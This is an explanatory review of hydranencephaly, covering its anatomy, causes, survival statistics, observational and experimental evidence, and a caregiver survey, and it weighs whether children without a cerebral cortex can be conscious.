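# Children with hydranencephaly and the question of consciousness without a cerebral cortex

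## What is hydranencephaly, and why does it matter for theories of consciousness?

Hydranencephaly is a rare condition in which a child loses most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth, including most of the cerebral cortex, their folded outer layer. Fluid fills the space inside a largely normal skull. Many affected babies die before birth or soon after it, but some live for years, and some of these children smile at a familiar voice and cry during medical procedures. These responses matter for theories of consciousness because neuroscientists commonly treat the cortex as the organ of consciousness, so one might expect a child without it to be unresponsive.

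In any other child, people take such a smile as a sign of pleasure. If experience needs a cortex, as is widely believed, these children feel no pleasure and the smile has some other explanation. If they do feel pleasure, then either experience doesn't need a cortex or the remnants of cortex that many of them keep are enough to support it. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker argued in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that experience doesn't need a cortex and that the upper brainstem may be able to support it by itself.

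### The brain in hydranencephaly

The cortex is the outer layer of the brain's two hemispheres and makes up most of the human brain's visible surface. The thalamus, a pair of egg-shaped masses deep in the middle of the brain, passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. The basal ganglia, clusters of cells around the thalamus, help to select and start movements. The brainstem lies below these structures and runs down into the spinal cord. Its top section is the midbrain, and its lower sections keep breathing and heartbeat going. The cerebellum, at the back, adjusts movement and balance. "Subcortical" refers to everything below the cortex.

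Merker uses "cortex" and "brainstem" more broadly than usual. His "cortex" includes the parts of the thalamus connected to it, and the "upper brainstem" in his argument is the midbrain together with the structures just above it. These include the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, temperature and other bodily needs, and a small, little-known region called the zona incerta. The brainstem left in these children is therefore more than a breathing centre.

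In the medical review *Hydranencephaly*, Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014) describe cerebral hemispheres that are wholly or almost wholly missing, with a sac of fluid in their place. The wall of the sac contains supporting cells and connective tissue but no neurons. The midbrain, cerebellum, thalamus and basal ganglia usually survive. Consistent with this, scalp electrodes pick up a flat or very weak signal, while the brainstem's response to sound can be normal.

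Hydranencephaly destroys most of the cortex, but seldom all of it. Pavone and colleagues cite an earlier review of published cases in which 19 of 22 surviving patches included some of the occipital lobe, the region at the back of the head that handles vision. These patches may not work, since tissue that shows up on a scan can still be scarred or cut off from the thalamus.

In rare cases, structures below the cortex are missing too. Wijerathne, Rathnayake and Ranaraja (2014), in *A rare variation of hydranencephaly*, described a girl who lacked the thalamus and basal ganglia as well as the cortex. She died of cardiac arrest at two weeks. According to Pavone and colleagues, survival depends on an intact brainstem, because the brainstem controls temperature, blood pressure and breathing. The children who live long enough to be studied are therefore a selected group. Their abilities are a guide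 to what a fairly healthy brainstem can do, and other children with the diagnosis may not share them.

### Causes

Most researchers think the hemispheres begin to form and then die for lack of blood. The two internal carotid arteries, which run up the front of the neck, normally supply most of the missing tissue. The parts that tend to survive, which are the brainstem, the cerebellum and the lower part of the occipital lobe, have a separate supply at the back. *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy*, a case report from 2026, still gives blockage of both carotids as the most widely recognised cause.

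An experiment on monkeys, published by R. E. Myers in 1969, supports this. According to Wijerathne and colleagues, Myers tied off both carotid arteries and the jugular veins of fetuses at different stages of pregnancy, then returned the fetuses to the uterus and let the pregnancies run to term. The newborns had hydranencephaly, mainly when he had operated early. Cutting off this circulation is therefore enough to cause the condition in monkeys, but the experiment doesn't show how often this is the cause in humans.

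Pavone and colleagues note that some autopsies found normal carotid arteries, which casts doubt on the carotid account. A blocked artery may reopen after the damage is done, but that possibility makes the account hard to test. Pavone and colleagues also report no case in which a scan showed a normal brain that later disappeared, so nobody has directly observed the process in a human fetus.

The newest evidence comes from *Post‐ischemic disruptive sequences* (Fisher, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a review of 46 autopsies of fetuses whose brains had received too little oxygen or blood. Three had hydranencephaly. The pathologists found no reason for a carotid blockage in any of the three, and all three had serious disease of the placenta. Two also had damage from poor blood supply in other organs. Fisher and colleagues infer that the whole fetus, not only the front of the brain, had probably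 received too little oxygen or blood.

All three fetuses also had an injured brainstem, although the brainstem is usually described as spared. Three cases are very few, and an autopsy series includes only fetuses that died or whose mothers ended the pregnancy. The discrepancy may arise because a fetus with damage to both the cerebral hemispheres and the brainstem is unlikely to survive to be examined by a neurologist as a child.

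Several things could set off the failure. Doctors have linked the condition to infections in the womb such as toxoplasmosis and cytomegalovirus, to cocaine, smoking and butane gas during pregnancy, and to the death of a twin that shared the placenta. Rare inherited syndromes account for some cases. In many cases, doctors find no trigger.

### Frequency, diagnosis and similar conditions

Tovar and Thoeny (2020), in *Unveiling what is absent within*, and Wijerathne and colleagues put the frequency of hydranencephaly at fewer than 1 in 10,000 births. Pavone and colleagues give about 1 in 5,000 continuing pregnancies. These figures could both be right if, as Pavone and colleagues say, many affected fetuses die before birth. Neither figure is precise, because doctors have often confused hydranencephaly with other conditions.

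Ultrasound can reveal hydranencephaly during pregnancy, usually from the second trimester on. After birth, magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) or computed tomography usually settles the diagnosis. An older method is to hold a bright light against the baby's head in a dark room, where a skull full of clear fluid glows. Without a scan, a doctor can miss the condition, because the brainstem controls most newborn behavior and the baby often sucks, swallows, cries and moves its limbs much as other newborns do. Sometimes the diagnosis comes only months later, when the baby misses developmental milestones.

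Doctors most often confuse hydranencephaly with hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the brain's inner chambers and presses the cortex outward against the skull, leaving it thin and distorted but still present. On a poor image, a very thin rim of cortex looks much like no rim at all. *Cerebrolith in hydranencephaly* (Atalar, 2025) describes a fetus referred for hydrocephalus at 26 weeks, but MRI then showed hydranencephaly with some occipital tissue left. Tovar and Thoeny estimate that about 1% of infants diagnosed with congenital hydrocephalus actually have hydranencephaly.

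The difference affects whether treatment helps the child. Pavone and colleagues describe a 1980 study that followed five infants with hydrocephalus and five with hydranencephaly for between 4 and 23 months. All ten received a shunt, a tube that drains excess fluid. The infants with hydrocephalus improved markedly, but those with hydranencephaly did not improve. A shunt can help in hydrocephalus by relieving pressure on the squashed cortex, but a child with hydranencephaly has almost no cortex to relieve.

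The online IAI essay *Is your brain really necessary for consciousness?* mentions a 60-year-old man whose head was full of fluid, with only a thin sheet of cortex, and who was active in a band and a choir. Because he still had some cortex, his case bears on how much cortex a person needs and how flexibly the brain can arrange it, but it cannot show whether experience is possible with none.

A baby with anencephaly, in the usual modern sense, is born without the vault of the skull or most of the brain beneath it. In hydranencephaly, the skull has closed and the baby's head may look normal. Older medical writing does not clearly distinguish the two. Merker treats "anencephaly" as a historical label for several kinds of radical damage to the hemispheres, including hydranencephaly. An old report of an "anencephalic" child may therefore concern a very different brain from the one a doctor today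 would expect.

### The course of the illness and the evidence on survival

The first year is usually the hardest. Seizures begin, muscle tone becomes abnormal, and many infants have trouble controlling their temperature or keeping food out of their lungs. The tissue that makes cerebrospinal fluid still works, and if the fluid does not drain, pressure rises and the head enlarges.

Tovar and Thoeny followed one boy through this period. Doctors had found the condition at 30 weeks of pregnancy, and he went home after birth with hospice care and a do-not-resuscitate order. His head measured about 40 centimetres around at birth and 64 at five months, when his family reported seizures and pauses in his breathing. He had a shunt at eight months and a feeding tube at 22 months, and at two he was still alive, in and out of hospital with lung infections. Merker reports that children who survive this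 period tend to stabilise once medication and shunting control the worst problems. They remain severely disabled, with stiff or weak limbs and often poor sight.

According to the medical literature, children with hydranencephaly usually die early. Pavone and colleagues write that most die in the womb and that the rest usually die in their first year, although the paper cites patients who reached 20, 22 and 32. Tovar and Thoeny say that most die within weeks or months of birth, but that survival past the age of five is becoming more common.

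Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, conclude by contrast that one should expect children born with hydranencephaly to live "as a matter of course". Barb Aleman had founded an internet support group for families, and from its contact list and records she collected dates of birth and death for 357 people with the diagnosis, born between 1979 and 2011. A small and roughly constant fraction of those still alive died in each age bracket. If a fraction *q* of the survivors dies in every half-year, the share alive after *n* half-years is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with no age that stands out as a natural limit. The oldest person in the sample was 33 years and 5 months when they made the calculation and 35 when they wrote the paper, and they regard her as the far end of a continuous range rather than an exception.

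That last step goes further than the data allow. The list includes only children whose families had received the diagnosis, found the group and wanted to join it. *A forensic case of hydranencephaly in a preterm neonate* describes a boy who was born at about 22 to 24 weeks, after a pregnancy his mother had denied, and died within hours. A family like his is very unlikely to join a mailing list for carers. The bias probably affects the upper end of the curve as well, because the group worked over the internet. By the time parents of a child born in 1979 could join, the child was either well into their teens or had been dead for years, and parents of a living child had more reason to join. The calculation also assumes that every diagnosis was correct, but the 357 could include a few long-lived people who actually had extreme hydrocephalus.

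The medical reports are also biased, because doctors see most of these children during the first, worst year and write up the cases they see. A forecast of early death can also affect how hard people try to prevent it. The two bodies of evidence are reasonably consistent if deaths are very common before birth and in the first weeks, and much rarer each year after that. In that case, the survival curve does not give a newborn's odds, but it does make long survival hard to dismiss as a curiosity. This matters for the question of consciousness because it means there are children of five or fifteen whose behaviour people can observe over years.

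### What "conscious" means here

Much of the disagreement about these children arises because "conscious" has several senses. The one at issue is phenomenal consciousness, or experience. A subject is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be that subject, as when one feels a pain or hears a tune. Merker uses the word this way and counts any experience as consciousness, however vague or simple.

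Self-awareness requires more than consciousness, because a creature must also be aware of itself as the one having the experience. Merker borrows a four-stage scale from Indian tradition, which runs from the bare "This." to "So this is I who am affected by this which is so." All four stages count as consciousness by his definition. A child could therefore be in pain without thinking about being in pain, and evidence that a child lacks self-awareness would not show that the child feels nothing.

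Creature consciousness means being awake and responsive to one's surroundings, whether or not one feels anything. A sleepwalker who steps around a chair may be responding to it without feeling anything, though people disagree about what sleepwalkers experience. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini used this distinction between responsiveness and feeling in a reply to Merker. He later published, in *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex*, a letter from a grandmother who had helped to raise a child with hydranencephaly to the age of four. She found the distinction instructive but thought that Piccinini had "ignored reality".

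Doctors say that patients are in a vegetative state when they go through cycles of sleep and waking but give no evidence of awareness of themselves or their surroundings. When the patient is a child whose brain never developed normally, they call it a developmental vegetative state. An influential task force of medical societies listed hydranencephaly as an example in 1994, and Aleman and Merker complain that it offered no evidence for doing so. Pavone and colleagues still write that most surviving patients live in a vegetative state, citing Merker's 2007 article, which argues against that classification.

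The label often rests on a general principle, the cortical requirement: no human being, or in a stronger version no animal, has experience without a working cerebral cortex. Anyone who accepts it can conclude from a brain scan alone that a child with hydranencephaly has no experience. Adult cases seem to support it, since massive damage to the cortex on both sides typically leaves an adult in a vegetative state. Merker accepts this but thinks the damage also disrupts brainstem systems that had come to depend on signals from the cortex. A brainstem that matured without those signals may work differently. If he is right, the adult cases do not settle whether the children have experience, and a finding that the children do would not show that an adult who loses the cortex still has experience.

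People on both sides of the debate tend to confuse the question of what these children can do with the question of whether they feel anything. Observers can answer the first, at least in principle, by patiently recording whether a child turns to a sound or reacts differently to a parent and a stranger. All the evidence on the second is indirect, as Aleman and Merker acknowledge, because experience is private to the person who has it. A critic can accept every report of a smile and still doubt that the child feels pleasure. A parent who is certain of the pleasure may be relying on an inference that works well for other children but that nobody has been able to check for this one.

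## What have doctors and experimenters found in these children?

Reported cases of hydranencephaly range from children who laugh when a parent plays with them to a 22-year-old woman who opened her eyes at a sound and did little else. Most of the detailed evidence for responsiveness comes from a medical paper on four children and from a week that Merker spent with five families. Experimenters have also tested whether people with the condition can learn, and doctors have recorded electrical signals from their brains. All of these studies are small, and most lack controls.

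### Children who respond to people and events

*Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children* (Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne, 1999) describes four children aged 5 to 17 who were born with little or no cerebral cortex. They could tell familiar people from strangers, turned towards things happening around them, preferred certain music and learned to connect one event with another. If consciousness requires a cortex, all four should have been in a developmental vegetative state. Scientific American's *Does Self-Awareness Require a Complex Brain?*, which draws on the paper, also mentions children who perk up when someone calls and who move towards objects they want. One boy was fascinated by his reflection in a mirror, although it is unclear whether he recognised himself.

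Merker reports that Shewmon and colleagues judged all four children to be conscious by the criteria of an ordinary neurological examination. In such an examination, the doctor infers awareness from signs that a patient notices things, such as following a face or reacting to a voice.

Merker calls this the only published assessment made under nearly ideal conditions, meaning that the children were medically stable and in the home surroundings they depend on. In a hospital, the child may be ill, drugged or exhausted by seizures, and most of the people in the room are strangers.

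A doctor can check in a few minutes whether a child turns towards a voice. A taste in music is harder to establish, because a child may be cheerful or drowsy for other reasons while a song is playing. Ruling that out takes many songs on many days, and the person who has listened to that many with the child is usually a parent. Merker's summary of the four cases does not separate what the doctors saw from what the families told them, so for readers who rely on it, the reports of orienting are probably more trustworthy than those of musical taste.

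Merker wanted more evidence than he could find in the medical literature. In February 2003 he joined Aleman's internet support group, and he eventually read more than 26,000 of its messages. He kept about 1,200 that contained informative observations or revealing incidents. In October 2004 he joined five of the families for a week in Florida, which included long visits to Disney World. The children were 10 months to 5 years old. He observed them in public and in private and recorded four hours of video.

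Bower reports in *Consciousness in the Raw* that each of the five children lacked roughly 80% of the brain, and that the damage came from strokes before birth or other medical problems shortly before or after it. If some of the children lost their cortex after birth, they differ slightly from the children in Merker's argument, whose brainstems matured without a cortex from early in pregnancy.

In Merker's description, the children reacted most readily to sounds, but also to striking sights. Their eyesight varied widely because hydranencephaly often damages the optic nerve. They smiled and laughed, and when they disliked something they fussed, arched their backs or cried. A familiar adult could build up a game that took the child from smiling to giggling, then to laughter and great excitement. The children responded differently to the voices of people they knew. They seemed to prefer a particular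 toy, tune or video, and apparently came to expect it at its usual time of day.

Some children also kicked at trinkets hanging in a special frame, which made a noise, or pressed switches that turned on their favourite toys, and they looked pleased or excited when it worked. Merker presumes that they had learned what their actions would do. He does not always make clear which of these behaviours he saw in Florida and which he read about in the messages.

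Merker's article includes a photograph of a three-year-old girl whose parents have just placed her baby brother in her arms. Her face is animated, but a photograph can't show how often she made the same face when nothing was happening, and the article doesn't give such counts for any child. If a child smiles during three out of every ten short stretches of the day whatever anyone does, a father who speaks to her ten times will see about three smiles. He may well remember those three and forget the seven times she didn't smile.

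Merker had no comparison group, used no standard scale and did not have the videos scored by someone who didn't know what the child was reacting to. Shewmon and colleagues also gave clinical descriptions of their four cases, without controls or blind scoring.

A better test would not be hard to design. Someone could play a child ten pairs of recordings, each pair in random order, of the mother and a stranger saying the same words at the same loudness. A second person, unable to hear the recordings, would score how strongly the child's face reacted to each one. If the child couldn't tell the voices apart, the chance of a stronger reaction to the mother in at least nine of the ten pairs would be (10 + 1)/2^10, or about 1%. That result would be far more convincing than a week of sympathetic observation, at least for that child and that ability.

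The 1,200 messages are also a selected sample, since Merker kept fewer than 5% of those he read and chose them for being informative. Parents are also more likely to write to a group about the day their daughter laughed at a song than about the many days when she didn't. The families in Florida were a selected group too, since their children were well enough to travel and spend days at a theme park.

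Because of these biases, we cannot say how common such behaviour is. They matter less to whether it occurs at all, because a few well-observed children would be enough to establish that. Merker's observations provide some support by agreeing with those of Shewmon and colleagues, but he knew their report and was developing a theory that predicted responsive children. It is reasonable to accept that some children with the diagnosis react to events around them with smiles, laughter and crying. It is plausible that they also recognise particular people, but the evidence is weaker, because they may be responding to differences in how a parent and a stranger speak, touch and play.

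### Patients with little or no sign of awareness

Bae, Jang and Park (2008), in *Prolonged survival to adulthood of an individual with hydranencephaly*, describe a very different patient, a woman of 22 and a half whose parents had abandoned her as a newborn. Public children's hospitals and nursing homes had looked after her since then. Doctors saw her because of a bedsore. She was bedridden and had a nasal feeding tube and a urinary catheter.

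She opened her eyes in response to sounds and painful stimuli, but the doctors found no definite awareness of her surroundings and no meaningful action. Her eyes did not move spontaneously or follow moving objects, and she did not react when something came towards them. A scan showed fluid where the cerebral hemispheres should have been, and electrodes on her scalp picked up no activity. These findings look much like those in a vegetative state.

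The case shows that some people with hydranencephaly give doctors no reason to infer awareness. Why she was so unresponsive is unclear, but her brainstem may not have worked properly, although it looked intact on the scan. Her eyes did not move by themselves, she had no gag reflex and her pupils barely reacted to light, and all three functions depend on the brainstem. She also lacked the sucking and grasping reflexes, which normally fade in infancy as the cortex matures and so might be expected to persist in someone without a cortex. Most of her cerebellum was missing as well, though it usually survives in this condition. If Merker is right that the upper brainstem can support experience, we would expect a patient with a damaged brainstem to seem unaware, so her case is only weak evidence against him.

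Her upbringing is another possible explanation. She had spent 22 years in institutions, and the report mentions no relative or long-standing carer who could say what she responded to, and no test with a familiar voice or a favourite object. The children in Florida had parents who played with them every day and knew how to make them laugh. Shewmon and colleagues suspect that a diagnosis of vegetative state can be self-fulfilling if it discourages people from stimulating the child. Her history is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't confirm it. Nobody can separate the effects of neglect from those of brain damage in a single patient whose early records are lost.

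The report also contradicts itself. The main text describes her muscles as spastic, but a caption calls them completely flaccid. The text lists the lower part of the frontal lobe among the surviving tissue, while another caption lists a remnant of the occipital lobe and probably part of the caudate nucleus, which belongs to the basal ganglia. These slips make it hard to compare her brain with those of more responsive patients, but they don't cast doubt on the main finding.

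McAbee, Chan and Erde (2000), in *Prolonged survival with hydranencephaly*, described two children who lived for 66 and 24 months. They also reviewed published cases of survival beyond six months to see how long these patients live and which clinical and laboratory findings go with long survival. They found that patients could live for up to 19 years, even with a flat electrical trace from the scalp and without the front parts of the brain. The woman described by Bae and colleagues had outlived everyone in the review, but long survival is not evidence of awareness.

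McAbee and colleagues also warn that some reported long survivors may really have had massive hydrocephalus or holoprosencephaly, in which the front of the brain fails to divide properly into two hemispheres. Responsive children may have been misdiagnosed in the same way. Merker's article includes a scan of hydranencephaly from a radiology teaching collection, but no scans of the five children he met.

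### Experiments on learning

A child who kicks a lot will hit the trinkets in front of her whether or not she has learned that they rattle. Two experiments tested more directly whether a person without a cortex can learn.

Tuber and colleagues (1980), in *Associative learning in premature hydranencephalic and normal twins*, studied twins, one of whom had no cerebral hemispheres. They repeatedly presented one stimulus followed by another, so that the babies could learn to expect the second. They then left out the second stimulus on test trials and measured heart rates. Both twins showed a cardiac orienting response, a brief change in heart rate that normally accompanies attention to something new.

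A sound can change a baby's heart rate by reflex, without any learning. When the experimenters leave out the expected second stimulus, nothing at that moment can trigger a reflex. If the heart rate still changes, that suggests the baby's nervous system had stored the connection between the two stimuli and roughly when the second was due. A delayed reaction to the first stimulus could look similar, so the timing of the change is important.

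The unaffected twin was a good control because the two babies had shared a womb and were born early. But the experiment included only one baby with hydranencephaly. The cortex is also immature in any young baby, so the unaffected twin may have relied on structures below it for this task too. The similarity between the twins is good evidence about what the lower parts of the brain can do early in life, but it does not show that an older child without a cortex would keep up with other children.

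Deiker and Bruno (1976), in *Sensory Reinforcement of Eyeblink Rate*, tested a different kind of learning in a patient with hydranencephaly who lived to 19. On three occasions, the patient blinked more often when they followed blinks with a touch. The patient's own behaviour brought about the touch, whereas the twins in the 1980 experiment only had to register that one event followed another.

The result counts as learning only if blinking increased because the touches followed blinks. Touch can also increase blinking by making people more alert or by triggering blinks directly. To distinguish these explanations, experimenters can give the same number of touches at times unrelated to the blinks and check whether the blink rate still rises. The three repetitions make chance an unlikely explanation, but touch that triggered blinks would have raised the rate all three times.

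The anatomical evidence in this case is unusually good. After the patient died, a pathologist examined the brain and found no cortex. Most reports of responsive children rely at best on a scan, which can miss a thin layer of tissue.

If both results are sound, a person without a cortex can do more than produce fixed reflexes, which makes it more believable when parents say that a child has learned to work a switch. Neither result shows that the learner felt anything. Adults can learn to blink before a puff of air without noticing that a tone comes before it. The word "reinforcement" doesn't imply pleasure either. Psychologists call a touch reinforcing if behaviour becomes more frequent when the touch follows it, and that definition would also apply to a creature with no conscious experience.

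### Electrical recordings

Doctors have used two main kinds of electrical recording in hydranencephaly. An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the ongoing activity that reaches the scalp, most of which comes from large groups of cortical neurons active at the same time. Evoked potentials are the much smaller responses to a stimulus, such as a click or a flash. To find them, a doctor repeats the stimulus many times and averages the recordings. Averaging *n* repetitions shrinks the random background by a factor of √*n* (about 32 for a thousand clicks) and leaves the response the same size.

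The EEG is usually flat in these children. But *Clinical aspects, neuroimaging and electrophysiological behavior of hydranencephaly*, a report on four children with blockages of both internal carotid arteries, discusses epileptic seizures and bursts of abnormal EEG activity that caused no visible symptoms. According to Pavone and colleagues, the seizures may start in a surviving rim of cortex or in the brainstem. Merker treats one type of seizure, in which a child briefly becomes unreachable and then "comes back", as evidence that the child is otherwise conscious.

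A flat EEG is a grave sign in most hospital patients, but in hydranencephaly it mainly confirms what the scan shows, since the tissue that normally produces the signal is missing. It is good evidence against a large area of working cortex near the scalp, but it can't rule out a small working patch deep in the brain. It also reveals little about the brainstem, whose activity is so faint at the scalp that doctors have to average many responses to detect it.

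*MRI and evoked potentials in a child with hydranencephaly* (1988) describes an infant whose MRI showed no cortical tissue but a structurally normal midbrain and hindbrain. Evoked potentials matched the scan, showing a loss of cortical activity and preserved brainstem function. *Hydranencephaly in neonates* (2008) reports two newborns who looked normal and had preserved responses to sound but none to visual stimuli.

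A normal brainstem response to sound means that signals travel from the ear up through the brainstem. This rules out deafness of the ear or auditory nerve as a reason for a child's silence and makes reports of children turning to voices more credible. It does not show that the child experiences sound, because the same response appears in people who are deeply asleep or under anaesthetic.

The missing visual response is harder to interpret. The usual visual evoked potential comes mostly from the cortex at the back of the head, so it can be missing because that cortex is gone or because the optic nerve never delivered the signal. If only the cortex is gone, the child may still react to light, because the eyes also send signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes and head. A child could use this route to turn towards a bright toy without any cortical response.

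Bae and colleagues, citing McAbee's review, note that some long-term survivors have had no visual or brainstem responses and have responded abnormally to touch. If such a child does not turn to her mother's voice, she may be unable to hear it. A hearing test could keep a doctor from mistaking deafness for a lack of awareness.

### The lack of new examinations since 2015

There appear to be no structured examinations of responsive children with hydranencephaly from 2015 to 2026, and no new learning experiments or series of evoked potentials. The closest successor to Merker's week is a questionnaire answered by 108 caregivers, published in 2014. Recent case reports mostly deal with medical problems. Tovar and Thoeny discuss how to anaesthetise such a child safely, and *Hydranencephaly in Neonate With Prenatal Exposure to Alcohol During Pregnancy* discusses causes and anatomy.

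Writers on consciousness still cite the older observations, and each retelling makes the evidence look a little broader than it is. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, a theoretical paper from 2019, quotes Merker's account of the four cases and the Florida week at length. Egnor (2025) calls a boy named Joey, who had no cerebral cortex, "clearly conscious", but this anecdote adds no documented examination to the evidence.

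Some papers also get details wrong. *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, from 2025, discusses a philosophical argument based on how these patients react to their main caregiver and to strangers. It describes the patients as unable to move because they have no motor cortex. That can't be true of all of them, since some of the children Merker described kicked at toys and pressed switches.

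Researchers have developed better ways to assess other children who can't speak. *Joint Neuropsychological Assessment through Coma/Near Coma and Level of Cognitive Functioning Assessment* (2020) covered 92 children and adolescents with severe brain injuries. When a patient was old enough for two scales, two neuropsychologists gave them on the same morning in random order, without knowing each other's results. Observations of children with hydranencephaly lack this kind of safeguard. But the study excluded anyone with a congenital condition, which ruled out these children.

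A standard scale might also miss the responses that the children's parents value most. *Neuropsychological assessment through Coma Recovery Scale-Revised and Coma/Near Coma Scale* (2022) reports that some children with brain injuries responded only with emotional reactions to personally meaningful stimuli, often smiling when a parent hugged or kissed them. The clinicians saw such smiles in children at low levels of consciousness, including some in a minimally conscious state, in which a patient shows slight or inconsistent signs of awareness. The clinicians normally used each child's favourite tunes and familiar voices in assessments, but left these out when giving the two scales so that every child would get the same test.

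Letting a parent stay in the room may help a child respond during an assessment. *Italian Coma Recovery Scale for Pediatrics (CRS-P)*, a 2025 study that tested a coma scale on healthy young children, kept caregivers present and cites evidence that their presence raises the scores of adults with disorders of consciousness. Even so, some of the healthy children got distracted or refused the examiner's requests. A child with hydranencephaly also has stiff limbs, poor sight and frequent seizures, so one unresponsive session would be very weak evidence of what she can do on a good day.

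## What did 108 caregivers report, and how far can their answers be trusted?

Caregivers see these children every day, so they can notice responses that a doctor would miss in a single visit. Aleman and Merker collected caregivers' reports through an online survey, which Aleman ran from March 2006 to the end of May 2007. She repeatedly invited families through the support group's mailing list and a hydranencephaly website. About 200 families, most of them in the United States, used these forums, and 108 caregivers took part. By then 29 of the children had died, so more than a quarter of the caregivers were probably answering from memory.

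The questionnaire had 408 questions, most of them about practical matters such as medication and equipment, because Aleman mainly wanted information that would help families look after their children. The 2014 paper covers the 106 questions that bear on awareness. About half had fixed answers, usually yes or no, and for most of the others the caregiver could describe what the child did. The questionnaire's purpose may have made the answers a little more trustworthy, since parents filling in a long form mostly about practical care have less reason to argue that their child is conscious.

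The survey contains only what caregivers wrote, and nobody examined the children for it. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, obscures this by writing that Aleman and Merker "made similar observations of over 100 children" to those of Shewmon and colleagues, who met the four children in their study.

### The answers

Around 90 caregivers answered a typical question. The table gives a selection of their answers.

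| Question about the child | Caregivers who answered | Yes | No | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels pain | 92 | 96% | 4% | |
| Hears | 95 | 93% | 0% | 7% "don't know" |
| Knows close family | 94 | 91% | 9% | |
| Smiles | 95 | 89% | 11% | |
| Knows family from strangers | 94 | 83% | 17% | |
| Responds to own name | 90 | 66% | 34% | |
| Sees | 91 | 31% | 30% | 39% "sometimes" |
| Reaches for objects | 90 | 26% | 74% | |
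| Says words and uses them meaningfully | 92 | 14% | 86% | |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part that hurt | 90 | 9% | 91% | |

Aleman also asked about the child's general mood. Of 98 caregivers, 58 chose "happy", 25 "quiet" and 13 "irritable", and two couldn't tell.

The written answers are more useful than the percentages because they describe behaviour. In 70 of 85 answers about how the child shows pain, caregivers mentioned crying, screaming or whimpering. They gave 298 written answers to six questions about recognition, comfort and awareness of the body, and mentioned smiling 89 times and turning the head 48 times. One grandmother wrote that her grandson smiled with her, laughed aloud for his mother and searched with his eyes for his teacher.

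Strangers often had the opposite effect. In 60% of 75 answers about how the child tells family from strangers, caregivers described withdrawal or distress. Some children went still and lowered their eyes, and one either screamed or acted as if she were asleep. A doctor is usually a stranger, so such a child could look much less responsive in a clinic than at home. But a child who is unresponsive for most of the day will also be unresponsive during most visits from strangers, and a parent could easily mistake this for shyness. To tell shyness from general unresponsiveness, someone would have to record how often the child goes still when no stranger is there.

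Two thirds of the caregivers said that the child could call attention to himself or herself, nearly always by voice. In 31 of 55 descriptions of when this happened, the situation was social. One boy squealed in the living room while his family was in the kitchen, until they came and talked to him. That report would be easy to check by filming him and comparing how often he squealed in company and alone.

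Other answers are weaker evidence of awareness. Of 78 caregivers, 74% said the child startled easily, and startling was also the most common answer when Aleman asked about other reactions to sound. The unresponsive woman whom Bae and colleagues described also opened her eyes at sounds, even though her condition resembled a vegetative state. The reports that a child responds differently to different people are therefore much stronger evidence against that diagnosis than reports that the child reacts to noise.

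Aleman asked the caregivers to try tickling the child with the child's own hand. Only 38% of 55 caregivers said the child reacted, and 22% of 45 said the reaction was the same as to ordinary tickling. Most people can't tickle themselves, so a weaker reaction might suggest that the child's brain distinguishes the child's own touch from someone else's. But the caregiver was moving the hand, and a "no" to the second question could also mean that the child didn't react at all.

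### The confidence rule and the composite portrait

Aleman and Merker wanted to know which traits are typical of hydranencephaly, so they graded each question by the gap between the percentages of "yes" and "no" answers. They place high confidence in a gap of 75 points or more, fair confidence in 50 to 75, low confidence in 25 to 50 and none in anything smaller. Asked whether the child knows family from strangers, 83% said yes and 17% said no. That 66-point gap gives fair confidence that the children typically do. Asked whether the child touches or turns to a part that hurts, 9% said yes and 91% said no, which gives high confidence that the children typically don't.

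The rule measures how common an answer is, not how accurate it is. If five people watch one child and agree that she recognises her mother, their agreement is some evidence that she does. In this survey, each caregiver described the child in their care, so agreement means that many caregivers gave the same answer about different children. If parents tend to see recognition in a smile, that tendency will widen the gap and raise the confidence rating. The rule can also give good evidence a low rating. Only 31% gave an unqualified "yes" about sight, but all of them may have been right about their own child.

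Chance also matters, at least for the middling answers. If the caregivers were a random sample of all caregivers, the standard error of the gap would be 2√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of the *n* caregivers who say yes. For the child's own name, *p* is 0.66 and *n* is 90, which gives about 10 points. The observed gap of 32 points would then be compatible with a true gap of about 12 to 52 points, which could mean anything from no confidence to fair confidence. Chance is much less of a concern for knowing close family, where the gap is 82 points with a margin of about 12 either way.

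Aleman and Merker then combine the traits that earned fair or high confidence into a portrait of a typical child. This child is aware of the surroundings, hears but sees poorly, knows family from strangers, and smiles, cries and reacts to pain. The portrait departs from their own tables in three places:

- It includes reactions to conspicuous visual objects and cites question A6, to which 76% of caregivers answered no. That question was about reactions other than turning the head or eyes. The question about turning the head would have been a better source, since 66% answered yes, but that earns only low confidence. The claim that the children react to light and dark is better supported, because 77% said that the child reacts when someone switches the room lights on or off.
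- It includes responding to one's own name, although the gap of 32 points earns only low confidence. Aleman and Merker admit that the answers on understanding speech fall short of their criterion, but make no such admission about the name.
- It treats the evidence on initiative as equivocal. The text appears to say that questions C4, C6 and C10 miss the criterion, although the wording is unclear. These questions concern reaching for objects spontaneously, having a yes/no response and taking turns in play. The "no" answers came to 78%, 85% and 84%, and the tables mark all three as earning fair confidence. Under the rule, the portrait should therefore say that a typical child does none of these things.

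All three departures from the rule make the child look more capable. The third probably matters least for judging awareness, because many of these children have limbs too stiff or weak to reach for a toy or take a turn, even if they wanted to. None of the three affects the answers about familiar voices and close family, which matter most to the case against a vegetative state.

A portrait built this way may also fit few real children. Thirteen of the "yes" answers reached fair or high confidence, with 77% to 96% of caregivers agreeing on each. If the answers were independent, the share of children with all thirteen traits would be the product of these percentages, about 16%. The answers are surely not independent, since a child who knows her mother's voice must also hear, so the true share is probably higher. But the paper gives only the percentages for each question, so readers can't work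 out how many children fit the whole description.

### Parental bias and other limits

Loving parents may see more in a child than is there, but Aleman and Merker argue that the caregivers often passed up the chance to exaggerate. Parents would presumably be glad to see a child rub a sore arm, and having "ever" turned towards the sore place would have been enough for a "yes". Yet 91% said no, even though 96% thought their child felt pain. Similarly, 87% said the child never peered around an obstacle to look at something, and 74% said the child didn't give hugs or kisses.

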